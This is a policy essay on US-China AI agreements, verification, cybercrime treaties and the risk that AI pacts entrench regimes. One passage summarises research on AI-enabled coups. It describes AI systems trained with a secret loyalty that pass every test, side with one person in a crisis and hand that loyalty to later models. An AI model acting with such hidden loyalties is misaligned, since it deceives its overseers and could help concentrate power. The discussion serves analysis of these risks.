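China restricted OpenClaw on its own and can lift the restrictions at any time. A limit agreed with a rival is harder to drop, so it should be better evidence of what a government wants to protect. But once people know an agreement's terms, they can read almost any motive into them. It is safer to first predict what a government would sign if it wanted to protect only the species, only the nation or only the regime, and then compare those predictions with what governments have signed.

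### Eight hazards and three governments

Suppose one government cares only about human survival, a second only about national survival, and a third only about the survival of its regime. All three believe the dangers are real, and each has a rival about as strong as itself.

| Hazard | To protect the species, it would sign | To protect the nation | To protect the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Strict limits on everyone's most capable systems, with inspectors | The same limits, if the rival cannot cheat | Limits that its own officials enforce, with accidents kept secret |
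| AI in nuclear command | Human launch decisions and limits on AI in warning systems | Human launch decisions, if it can still retaliate in time | Human launch decisions, if the human is the ruler |
| Engineered pandemics by non-state groups | Checks on DNA orders and on AI help, and public warnings | Checks on DNA orders and on AI help | The same checks, but no duty to warn the public |
| Attacks on infrastructure | A ban on attacks that could kill very many people or start a great war | A ban that binds its rival at least as much as itself | Joint action against criminals and rebels |
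| Seizure of power with AI | Limits on anyone who might make a tyranny permanent, including rulers | A ban on helping plotters in other countries | Limits on generals and companies, but not on the ruler |
| AI-spread political dissent | Nothing | A ban on foreign interference | A promise by each side to suppress the other's critics |
| AI used for repression | Nothing, unless the repression could become permanent | Nothing | Nothing |
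| The race to superintelligence | A stop for everyone, with inspectors | A stop with inspectors, unless it expects to win safely | A stop without foreign inspectors |

The three governments agree most closely on stopping terrorists from using AI to design a contagious disease, since none of them gains from letting strangers make one. All three would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders, and would stop AI systems from giving expert help with dangerous viruses. The government that puts regime survival first would be less willing to promise a prompt public warning, since an outbreak might embarrass it.

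They also agree that a person should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The government concerned with human survival would go further and limit the use of AI in attack-warning systems, because a president who believes a false warning may still order a launch. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He might have found this harder if a usually reliable machine had already analyzed the evidence for him.

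A government concerned with national survival wants its own power stations to be safe but may also want the ability to black out its rival's cities in a war, so it would more readily agree to pursue criminals than to disband its own hackers. A government concerned with regime survival also worries that a long blackout would bring angry people onto the streets. Elected leaders feel some of this pressure too. KJZZ reports that growing technology outages in the United States led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director shortly before the Shenzhen summit.

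All three governments would like to limit loss of control and the race to superintelligence, but they disagree about the terms. A government that puts human survival first would accept even a pact that left its country permanently behind. One that puts national survival first would reject such a pact, and one that puts regime survival first would refuse inspectors whose findings might help its opponents, as in the earlier calculation of a ruler's risk.

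The last kind of disagreement is about whether something is a hazard at all. Suppose an AI system writes millions of persuasive messages urging people to demonstrate against their rulers. This need not kill anyone, so a government concerned only with human survival has no reason to stop it. It may even have a reason to protect such messages, because free discussion helps people notice dangerous technology. A government concerned with national survival objects only if a foreign state is behind the messages. A government concerned with its own survival objects whoever wrote them, and for the same reason it would refuse any limit on its own use of AI to find and arrest the demonstrators.

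### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

On 16 November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. Both governments reported that the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

In Lima, Xi accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the statement did not cover the warnings and recommendations on which a leader would base that decision. Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had endorsed a broader text. It called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use.

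The two governments later agreed, when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, on a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and on a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), lists the dialogue seventh of eight items.

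*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which is almost the same except that it refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)". The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use this term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and it continued to use "AI".

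The two texts use different names but probably cover the same systems, because Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. If the word meant only machines far more capable than people, the channel might have nothing to report, because such machines may not exist yet.

More importantly, the governments have not defined an "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody outside the talks knows what each side would have to tell the other. The 1986 nuclear notification convention, by contrast, defined what triggers notification, which is a release of radioactive material that may cross a border.

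Before the summit, according to Stan, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. An American official would probably think of an AI agent hacking a power company. But in Chinese official usage, national security includes political security, so a foreign chatbot that helped people organise protests could also count. The two governments could therefore agree to the American wording while having different threats in mind.

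The hazards that Treasury Secretary Bessent has named for discussion are easier to agree on. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists them as AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. All three imaginary governments would want to discuss these.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described the dialogue as grounded in "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the summit that respect includes respecting each country's choice of social system. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports Wang's explanation alongside the leaders' agreement to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Perhaps Beijing expects Washington not to use AI, or the talks about it,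 against party rule. But Chinese diplomats use the same language about trade, so it is weak evidence of what they want from talks on AI.

The next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, produced the pledge on military decisions. Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). He did not explain what makes an action major. A drone that chose and killed a single target by itself might not count, and a cyberattack on a radar station might not either.

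The Chinese account is weaker. In *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), Xi says the two countries "should" ensure that AI is always under human control. This is one leader's wish, whereas the same account records other matters as agreed by the two sides. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

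| Commitment | Did both governments publish it? | Legally binding? | Does anyone check it? | Does it limit AI development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (Lima, 2024) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dialogue on AI (Washington, 2026) | Yes | No | Each side can see whether the other attends | No |
| Channel for AI incidents (Washington, 2026) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Humans in military decisions (Shenzhen, 2026) | No, only an American official announced it | No | No | No |

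None of these commitments caps the computing power a developer may use, requires a company to test a model before releasing it, obliges either government to stop a dangerous project, or allows anyone to carry out inspections. Washington tries to slow Chinese development by restricting chip sales, but these restrictions are not part of any agreement with China.

The American government has also tried to limit the scope of the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China wants to give the United Nations a central role. It could expect support in a UN body from many countries that share its views on sovereignty, so its preference does not necessarily show greater concern for humanity.

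### Cheap promises and the balance of power

A simpler theory is that governments may sign whatever requires no sacrifice, largely regardless of what they want to protect. The Lima statement fits this theory well. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep people involved in decisions on nuclear use, and there was no sign that Xi planned to give AI control of China's nuclear weapons. Agreeing to a telephone line also requires little sacrifice.

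The theory needs an independent measure of how much an agreement requires states to give up. Otherwise, every agreement will seem, after the event, to have required little. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, at least judged the difficulty before the outcome was known. He told The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that the two sides might start with "something relatively easy", by which he meant farm trade. He placed AI among the contentious issues. The leaders still made a pledge on AI, which suggests that he overestimated its difficulty or that they found a part of the subject on which promises were easy.

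Ease of verification does not explain why governments made the AI agreements, though it may explain the cold-war arms treaties, which limited missile silos and other things that satellites could see. An American inspector touring a Chinese command post could not tell from the equipment whether an officer would use his own judgment in a crisis, and software that requires his approval could be changed the next day to act without it.

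A better explanation is that governments accept limits that leave the balance of power unchanged. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, who thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Trump said in the same week that "whoever wins SI wins". A cap on development would stop the leader from increasing its lead, so Washington has a reason to refuse one. The same article calls three-way nuclear talks unfair because China's arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. China, in other words, resists limits that might keep it behind.

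Every AI commitment so far has cost states little and left the balance of power unchanged, so it is hard to tell which of these explains why they agreed. A better test would be whether they sign a commitment that is expensive but affects both sides equally, since low cost could not then be the reason. One example is a requirement that each government spend a tenth of its AI budget on safety research.

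The two governments have announced no joint rule on checking DNA orders, which counts against all the explanations. These checks are cheap, a government can test them by placing suspicious orders, and they do not affect the military balance. They also protect the species, the nation and the regime. Perhaps officials have not got round to a rule, or the protocol on non-state groups that Bessent proposed in May will eventually include one. States leave many useful agreements unsigned because few people in power have time for them, so a missing agreement is not always a sign of hidden fear.

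### Detecting cheating without exposing secrets

A cap on AI development would need inspection, and inspection has often ruined arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why states spend so much on weapons when they could agree to buy fewer and be just as safe. They argue that inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also show a rival where to aim its missiles or how weak the country is, and so make an attack more attractive. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection would expose cheating without leaving the inspected country too vulnerable.

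Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, great-power competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40% of all military build-up worldwide over two centuries. Mistrust alone may not explain such failures to limit arms, since it can be a reason to accept inspectors as well as to refuse them.

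The Iraqi case also suggests how a regime's fear for its survival might make the trade-off harder. The units that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons from UN inspectors in the 1990s also guarded him against coups. An inspector who learned how they hid the weapons would also learn something about how to reach Saddam, and American intelligence did use the inspections to gather such information. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed barracks of his guards and offices of his security services, as well as suspected weapons sites.

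The same thing could happen with data centres. To use invented numbers, suppose a country has ten large data centres, and inspectors must regularly visit at least six to be confident of finding a secret attempt to train a forbidden system. The country could open seven without exposing military secrets, so if its government worried only about foreign attack, an agreement would be possible. But suppose the police use three of those seven to run systems that watch the population. A ruling party that fears what citizens would do if they learned the details will open only the other four, too few for inspectors to be confident of catching a violation.

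Military and political secrets need protection from different people. An army wants to hide the position of its missiles from the enemy's government, so it may gain little from that government's promise to tell nobody else. A ruling party may mind very little if American officials know how it watches dissidents, since they probably know a good deal already, but it would hate to see the details in a newspaper. A promise of confidentiality might therefore reassure the party more than the army, but only if the party trusted the other government not to publish.

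Technology could also reduce the number of visits inspectors need. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare these records with the developer's account of the training run to learn whether it broke the rules, without watching all the work as it happened. If this cut the necessary visits from six to four in the example, the party could sign. Nobody has yet tried such a system between rival states, and a government could still hide chips from inspectors.

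Democracies also have secrets to protect from inspectors. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it thought they would endanger confidential business information and its defence against biological weapons. American AI companies are also unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. So a Chinese refusal to open data centres would not by itself show that the Communist Party fears for its rule. An offer to allow inspections of all data centres except those used by the police would be better evidence of that fear.

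### When governments call political speech a weapon

Governments have already argued for years about whether political speech counts as a shared danger from technology. In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the United Nations a draft code of conduct on what they called "information security". American and European officials usually spoke of "cybersecurity", meaning the protection of computers, networks and the data in them. "Information security" also included protection from the content of that data.

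Under the draft, states were to cooperate against online crime and terrorism, a goal few governments would oppose. They were also to curb information that incited "terrorism, secessionism or extremism" or that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability. An essay by a Chinese exile on an American website could not damage any computer, but it might have fallen under this clause, and the American government would then have had to consider suppressing it.

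The four governments, together with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, submitted a revised code in January 2015. They moved the reference to political stability from the clause on harmful information to one under which states would promise not to use networks to undermine one another's stability. The revised code still asked governments to curb information that incited separatism or extremism. Governments could apply this to political opponents, as a Russian court showed in 2021 when it declared the organisations of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny extremist.

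The United States, Britain and other Western governments refused to support either version, objecting that the text would give governments an excuse to censor the internet. The General Assembly never adopted it. Western governments had interests at stake as well as principles. The United States paid for software that helped people in China and Iran get around censorship, and other governments could have cited a promise not to undermine political stability to oppose that work.

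In the same year, the two sides agreed about infrastructure. Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, wrote a report for the United Nations that listed voluntary rules for states. One was that a state should not knowingly use computers to damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The governments could accept a rule that protected power stations but not one that protected rulers from criticism, even though both rules concerned the same networks. The table predicts this result if some of the governments wanted to protect their regimes and others did not share that aim.

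The rule on infrastructure had no inspectors, and governments may not have kept it. In February 2024 American agencies said that hackers working for the Chinese state had hidden in the networks of American energy, water and transport companies, apparently to be able to disrupt their services in a crisis. China denied it. The agreement may therefore show only that both sides were willing to condemn such attacks in public.

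American lawmakers also fear political content, at least from abroad. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or lose access to American users. Supporters said Beijing could collect Americans' data and secretly influence what they saw. This is the position of the nation's government in the table, which objects to foreign manipulation. But politicians can easily describe their own critics as foreign tools, so the distinction between foreign manipulation and domestic criticism protects free speech only as long as courts or voters make politicians prove the accusation.

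### The cybercrime convention

Russia then tried to change the law on cybercrime. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a new treaty, which the United States and the European Union opposed. In 2021 Russia submitted a draft that covered online extremism and would have made it a crime to use the internet to call for the violent overthrow of another country's government. During the negotiations, China proposed making it a crime to spread false information that could cause serious social disorder.

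Western governments joined the talks to rewrite the treaty. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December 2024. Its list of crimes includes breaking into computers, interfering with data, online fraud and the sexual abuse of children. It omits the crimes of extremism and incitement that Russia proposed and the crime of spreading false information that China proposed. Under one article, nothing in the convention permits states to suppress human rights, including freedom of expression. Iran tried to delete this article in August 2024 and lost by 102 votes to 23.

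The disagreement survived in the convention's rules on sharing evidence. A government can ask another for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years, even if the crime didn't involve a computer. If a country punishes insults to its president with five years in prison, it can use the convention to ask for a critic's emails. The other government may refuse, for instance if it thinks the request is meant to punish someone for his political opinions, but the convention doesn't require it to refuse.

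The governments that wanted to treat speech as a threat lost the argument over the list of crimes, but they gained a procedure that they might use against speech. How well the safeguards work will depend on the officials who receive the requests. A careful ministry in Stockholm will probably refuse to help arrest a poet, but an autocrat who hopes for a favour in return may quickly hand over the poet's emails.

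In October 2025 dozens of states, including Russia, China and members of the European Union, signed the convention in Hanoi. The United States did not sign there. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

An agreement on AI could divide in the same way. Negotiators might reject a Chinese request to count political messages as AI incidents, but set up a channel through which either government could ask the other to identify anyone who had used an AI system in a "serious incident". If each government decided for itself which incidents were serious, the Chinese Communist Party could use the channel to identify its critics without mentioning dissent.

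Democratic governments have also been cautious about limiting their own use of AI. The Council of Europe, which promotes human rights in 46 countries, opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it. Unlike the American and Chinese statements, it is a treaty, and it addresses the use of AI against people's rights. But states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. A government that spied on its opponents would very likely say it was protecting national security.

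### Coups with AI

Governments of all kinds might agree more easily on the threat of a coup than on political speech. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a British research group, argue that a very small group could seize power if advanced AI did the work of everyone who might otherwise refuse to help.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. First, a leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Second, somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems. For example, an executive at an AI company might train a system to behave normally in every test but take his side in a crisis, and the army might then buy it. The system could also pass on its loyalty to later models it helped build. Third, a few people might have access to AI much better than anyone else's and use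 it to plan a takeover, break into computers or design weapons.

The leaders of the United States and China would both fear that AI in their own military was secretly loyal to someone else, and each might suspect the other country of planting that loyalty. They therefore share an interest in methods for detecting secret loyalties, and scientists could develop some of these methods together without revealing how either military works. This is one of the few AI risks where fear for the regime's survival would make a government want more safety research soon.

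Foreign governments also have reason to fear a coup in a nuclear state. In August 1991 hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea and took the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. For three days, foreign governments could not be sure who controlled the Soviet arsenal. But governments have often encouraged coups against their rivals, as Britain and the United States did in Iran in 1953. A government that sold AI systems abroad might want to hide a loyalty to itself in them, and would then not want everyone to learn how to detect it.

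The bigger obstacle is that Davidson and colleagues include heads of state among the people who might attempt a coup. They want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup no matter who gives the order, and they want governments to share powerful systems among several branches so that no one person controls them. An incumbent would gladly see such rules applied to a company or a general, but he may be less willing to let a legislature inspect the systems that serve his own office. A government that protected the species, on the wider definitions, would want the rules to cover that office too, because a tyranny that nobody could overthrow might last forever.

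Rulers have already agreed, in a small way, to protect their own kind. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the joint text from Shenzhen, has only four points, none of them on AI. The fourth says that a nuclear war must never be fought. The third says that respect for the immunities of state officials is "of paramount importance" and that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. The court has had a warrant out for Vladimir Putin since March 2023. None of the three countries belongs to the court, and the United States has long objected to it partly to protect its soldiers, but the third point does protect leaders and their officials.

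The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump also told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. This was probably only a courtesy, but a leader who believed it would think that his own fall, or Xi's, would endanger everyone else.

### Where the predictions part

Governments that protect the species differ most clearly from those that protect their regimes over political dissent and repression. They also differ over seizures of power when the person who might seize it is already in office. On loss of control and the race to superintelligence, they differ over the terms of an agreement, especially who may inspect and who learns of an accident. They hardly differ over nuclear command and engineered diseases, the hazards on which the two governments have found it easiest to make joint statements.

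The AI agreements between the United States and China therefore reveal very little about what either side wants to protect. Even much stronger agreements would reveal little, because an agreement contains only what both sides accept. If Beijing wanted a ban on political messages and Washington refused, the final text would not include the ban, and neither side would appear to have cared about it. The code of conduct is more informative than the treaty that followed it, because it contains what China and Russia asked for before they had to compromise.

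The Chinese and Russian governments could justify a proposal by saying that separatism threatens the nation, and in some cases they would be right. Inciting a province to secede by force threatens national survival on almost any definition. A proposal is better evidence of fear for the regime when it covers people who want to keep the country whole but change who governs it, as Navalny did.

Beijing has made no public proposal of this kind for the AI dialogue. If its negotiators asked to report foreign chatbots' criticism of the party as "incidents", that would be fairly good evidence that they wanted the channel to protect the regime. If they offered to let foreign experts examine a dangerous accident and publish the results in Chinese, that would be good evidence that they did not. One could similarly test an American president by asking him to give Congress the same warnings about American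 AI systems that he had promised Xi.

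## The costs of resting a pact on rulers' fear for their power

Negotiators who want more than joint statements could tell Trump and Xi that uncontrolled AI threatens their own power. This is accurate advice if Tegmark is right that losing control of AI would remove rulers even where it killed nobody. But a ruler who signs a pact to keep his power will also judge every clause by how it affects his power.

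### Selfish reasons for public works

In the hot summer of 1858, the Thames smelled so strongly of sewage that members of Parliament could hardly work in their building beside the river. Cholera had been killing Londoners since 1832, but Parliament now passed a law to pay for new sewers within a few weeks. The members acted partly for their own comfort, but the sewers also protected people in streets they had never visited.

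A ruler who prevents human extinction saves everyone else too, whatever his reasons. If selectorate theory is right that leaders put staying in power first, fear of losing it may be the only motive strong enough to make him act.

Rufo Guerreschi, who leads a coalition of ten organisations campaigning for a US-Chinese AI treaty, is trying a version of this on Trump. He and his colleagues have profiled people who might influence the president, including JD Vance, Elon Musk and Steve Bannon, and want them to recommend the treaty. They argue that it would spare Trump and his family immense risks to their lives and let him retire in 2029 with a legacy "worth 100 Nobel Peace Prizes". There is no sign yet that this has worked.

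This pitch appeals to a president's concern for his life, family and reputation, all of which he can keep after he leaves office. Foreign inspectors would hardly threaten any of them, so a president who feared for them would have little reason to weaken the treaty. The pitch would work less well on a dictator who expects his successors to shoot him, because making him fear for his life would also make him fear for his power.

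### Whose control "human control" means

A ruler who signs out of fear for his power may understand "human control" as his own control. Campaigners for a pact also use the phrase. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by staff of the campaign group ControlAI, starts from the danger of human extinction. Under the plan, governments would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then create international institutions that could withstand rivalry between states, and finally develop "transformative AI under human control". The future it aims for "requires us to be in control" of what we create. "Us" plainly means humanity, but there is no office through which humanity as a whole could switch a machine off.

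Two draft treaties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, differ on who would decide. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of 15 countries that would decide most matters by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten.

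Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a council that would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), even a medium-sized training run would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the agreement can respond quickly, and they think it has to reflect who has power. In practice, "human control" would then mean control by whoever governed in Washington and Beijing, with no vote for Brazilians or for the American or Chinese opposition.

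The best reply is that people can replace a bad ruler later but could not replace a machine that had taken over. Requiring both governments' consent would also stop either from controlling the technology alone. Scher and colleagues add that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people, probably at a private company, would control the first superintelligence.

This is a good reply as long as rulers can be replaced, and advanced AI might change that. Legislatures can help by deciding for themselves what human control requires. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgment in the American military's use of AI. Congress had not passed either by late November. In China, nobody outside the party could write such a law.

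### Safety measures that work against dissent

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse parts of their agreement, including the central control of AI hardware, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. The draft on the book's website allows inspectors to monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who once did research the treaty restricts. A government that already watches its scientists could cite the treaty to justify watching them more closely. *Stable totalitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that totalitarians could capture institutions created to enforce rules on dangerous technology, though it considers this unlikely.

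Limits on open models carry a similar danger. Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's permission, whether to plan a cyberattack or, for a student in Beijing, to learn about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about four and five times as many, respectively. People could keep using both, but nobody could legally train a new model on that scale, whether open or closed. A ruling party might welcome the limit for reasons that have little to do with preventing extinction. It might also ban open models altogether and claim that the treaty required it.

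However, a weaker agreement could eventually need more surveillance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. They would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After four years of improvement at that rate, about a fifth of one H100 could do what once took 16. Most home computers have between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, so governments would have to monitor people's homes to enforce the same limit on capability. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better methods, which they think would affect only thousands or tens of thousands of specialists.

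Someone who values privacy might therefore accept early limits on research. Even Nick Bostrom, whose "vulnerable world hypothesis" alarmed Hobson and Corry, wrote that the strength of the case for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. A commenter quotes the passage in a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*.

Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, openness and oversight by several countries as safeguards against abuse. These safeguards usually need officials who can say no to the government. ControlAI's plan also relies on such officials. It would make national AI regulators largely independent of politicians and give them power to stop training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies.

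One critic of the plan argued that regulatory independence is not even an aspiration in China. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock market flotation of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute. Its founder, Jack Ma, had just publicly criticised financial regulation. A regulator with the power to dissolve AI companies might be used in the same way against an entrepreneur who annoyed the Communist Party.

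Local officials could also undermine the plan. When Beijing ordered air pollution cuts in the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors. The critic concluded that the party might enforce a treaty better by involving itself directly, perhaps through its committees inside AI companies. This might well make the world safer from a runaway AI, but it would also give the party a stronger hold on the companies.

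Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work at civil nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese regulators, who belong to ministries led by the party. Competent regulators and some foreign verification may therefore be enough, even if the regulators are not independent of the party. But the party has less to hide at a reactor than in a data centre, which can hold records of what citizens say.

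### When a ruler stops being afraid

A ruler who limits AI because it might overthrow him has no reason to continue once he believes it will obey him. If he is wrong, everyone is in danger, and even if he is right, he may be a danger to the people he governs and to people abroad.

Trump's fear already seems limited. After the Shenzhen summit, Frudd quotes him as being open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". In September his Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The Shenzhen pledge may not rule this out, since it calls for people to be involved in all military decisions but does not limit how much AI an army may use. Still, the command suggests that the administration trusts itself to control most of what it builds.

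Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last decades. They would lift it only after researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and governments had strong controls against misuse. They add that world leaders "may also wish" to require progress on the problem of concentrated power. Since this condition is optional, leaders who liked concentrated power could leave it out. If the American and Chinese governments both came to believe they could control superintelligence, they could amend the agreement together. Either could also withdraw on its own after giving 12 months' notice.

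Defenders of appealing to rulers' self-interest can answer that few motives last for decades, and that a good treaty makes leaving slow and difficult. By the time a ruler changed his mind, inspectors would know where his chips were. Under MIRI's agreement, the other members could use the 12-month withdrawal period to make sure the departing country could not build superintelligence.

Outside pressure would work better against a small country than against a great power. It did not even work against North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It is hard to see who would take chips away from the United States or China. The critic of ControlAI's plan pointed out that China also has more reason to comply while it needs foreign chips than it will once it can make enough good ones itself. If so, the pact would have to rely longest on a ruler's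 fear where outside pressure is weakest.

### Dictatorship as the catastrophe

Some people would object to a pact that strengthened the Communist Party even if it removed the risk of extinction. Their best argument comes from the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), which considers whether a totalitarian government might come to rule the whole world and never fall.

In a blog summary of the chapter (Econlib, 2005), Caplan writes that the worst regimes of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat, while the Soviet and Chinese regimes became milder after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world has been lucky.

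Caplan's answer depends on succession. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders is as ruthless as the one before. Future leaders who see that people in freer countries live better may lose faith in the system. The regime could keep them ignorant of the outside world, but then it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. In Econlib (2010), Caplan argues that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation was not "evil enough" to keep power. He thinks Stalin would have murdered a few million people and survived.

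A totalitarian world government would avoid this difficulty because it would have no rivals to fall behind and its officials would have no freer country to envy. Better surveillance might also help it identify officials who had lost faith, drugs that lengthened a dictator's life might postpone the succession, and a sufficiently capable and obedient AI might enforce his wishes after his death.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government will arise within a thousand years and then last for a thousand more, though he admitted this was guesswork. He also warned people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity that "unification itself is the greater threat" (reproduced in Econlib, 2008). Yet he said he had never lost sleep over the danger and told his readers not to either.

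The evidence for Caplan's theory is thin because there have been few totalitarian states. North Korea's rulers have kept power for three generations next to a much richer and freer country, so a neighbour's example does not always weaken a regime, though isolation has kept North Korea poor. Ilya Somin, writing at the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, shares Caplan's worry but thinks that even a world government would probably not become totalitarian within a century or two. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower than 5%, because most long-lasting tyrannies would eventually end. It also says that some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the danger.

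How bad a world dictatorship would be depends partly on what prospects it left humanity. 80,000 Hours quotes Toby Ord, who counts a tyranny as an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of those prospects, and calls it a dark age if it leaves them intact when it ends. A permanent dictatorship would deprive later generations of a good future, as extinction would, and might be worse because people would have to live under it.

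Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pact would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%. An American who thinks permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction should accept the pact unless it raises the risk of dictatorship by more than 15 percentage points. If he thinks dictatorship is half as bad, he should accept an increase of up to 30 points. Guerreschi understands why many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that led to an authoritarian dystopia. With these numbers, they would be right only if the treaty made dystopia much more likely.

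A ruling party that expected to run the dictatorship would not see it as a harm. The party's survival could then be part of what the American wants the pact to prevent. Beijing, in turn, might fear that an American president or company would use superintelligence to rule everyone else.

But the catastrophe Caplan describes is a totalitarian government of the whole world. On his account, rival countries keep a party that rules only one country from lasting forever. Americans who agree with him can therefore sign a pact with the Chinese Communist Party without wanting it to govern China forever, as long as they make sure the pact does not help it do so.

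### Clauses that both could accept

The two sides could disagree about who should govern China in 2100 and still accept some of the same clauses:

| Clause | A party that puts its own rule first | A government that fears permanent dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on the computing power used to train any model | Accepts, if it binds the rival too | Accepts, since it also delays AI that could make a tyranny permanent |
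| A register of large groups of AI chips | Accepts, if inspectors do not see what the police run on them | Accepts |
| No training above the cap unless both governments agree | Accepts | Accepts, since neither can decide alone |
| Monitoring of where AI researchers live and work | Accepts gladly | Allows only interviews about forbidden research |
| Asylum for officials who reveal secret AI projects | Refuses | Accepts, if it is willing to protect its own officials too |
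| A promise to protect each other's system of government | Accepts gladly | Refuses |

The first three clauses, which resemble what Scher and colleagues propose, could form the core of a pact. They would make superintelligence less likely without prescribing how anyone should govern. Supporters of the "verified slowdown" described in Axios' *First look* (2026) have a similar hope. Under that plan, companies in several countries would take perhaps a decade over what might otherwise take a year. Supporters think this would reduce both the risk of losing control of AI and the concentration of AI power in countries and companies.

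The asylum clause, in the draft on the book's website, covers public officials and their families and forbids governments to imprison them. If a Chinese official reported a secret project, Beijing would presumably regard him as a spy. An American president might not be much more forgiving of an official who reported one to an agency with Chinese members. The two governments could instead let inspectors interview staff in private, but only about undeclared chips and forbidden training.

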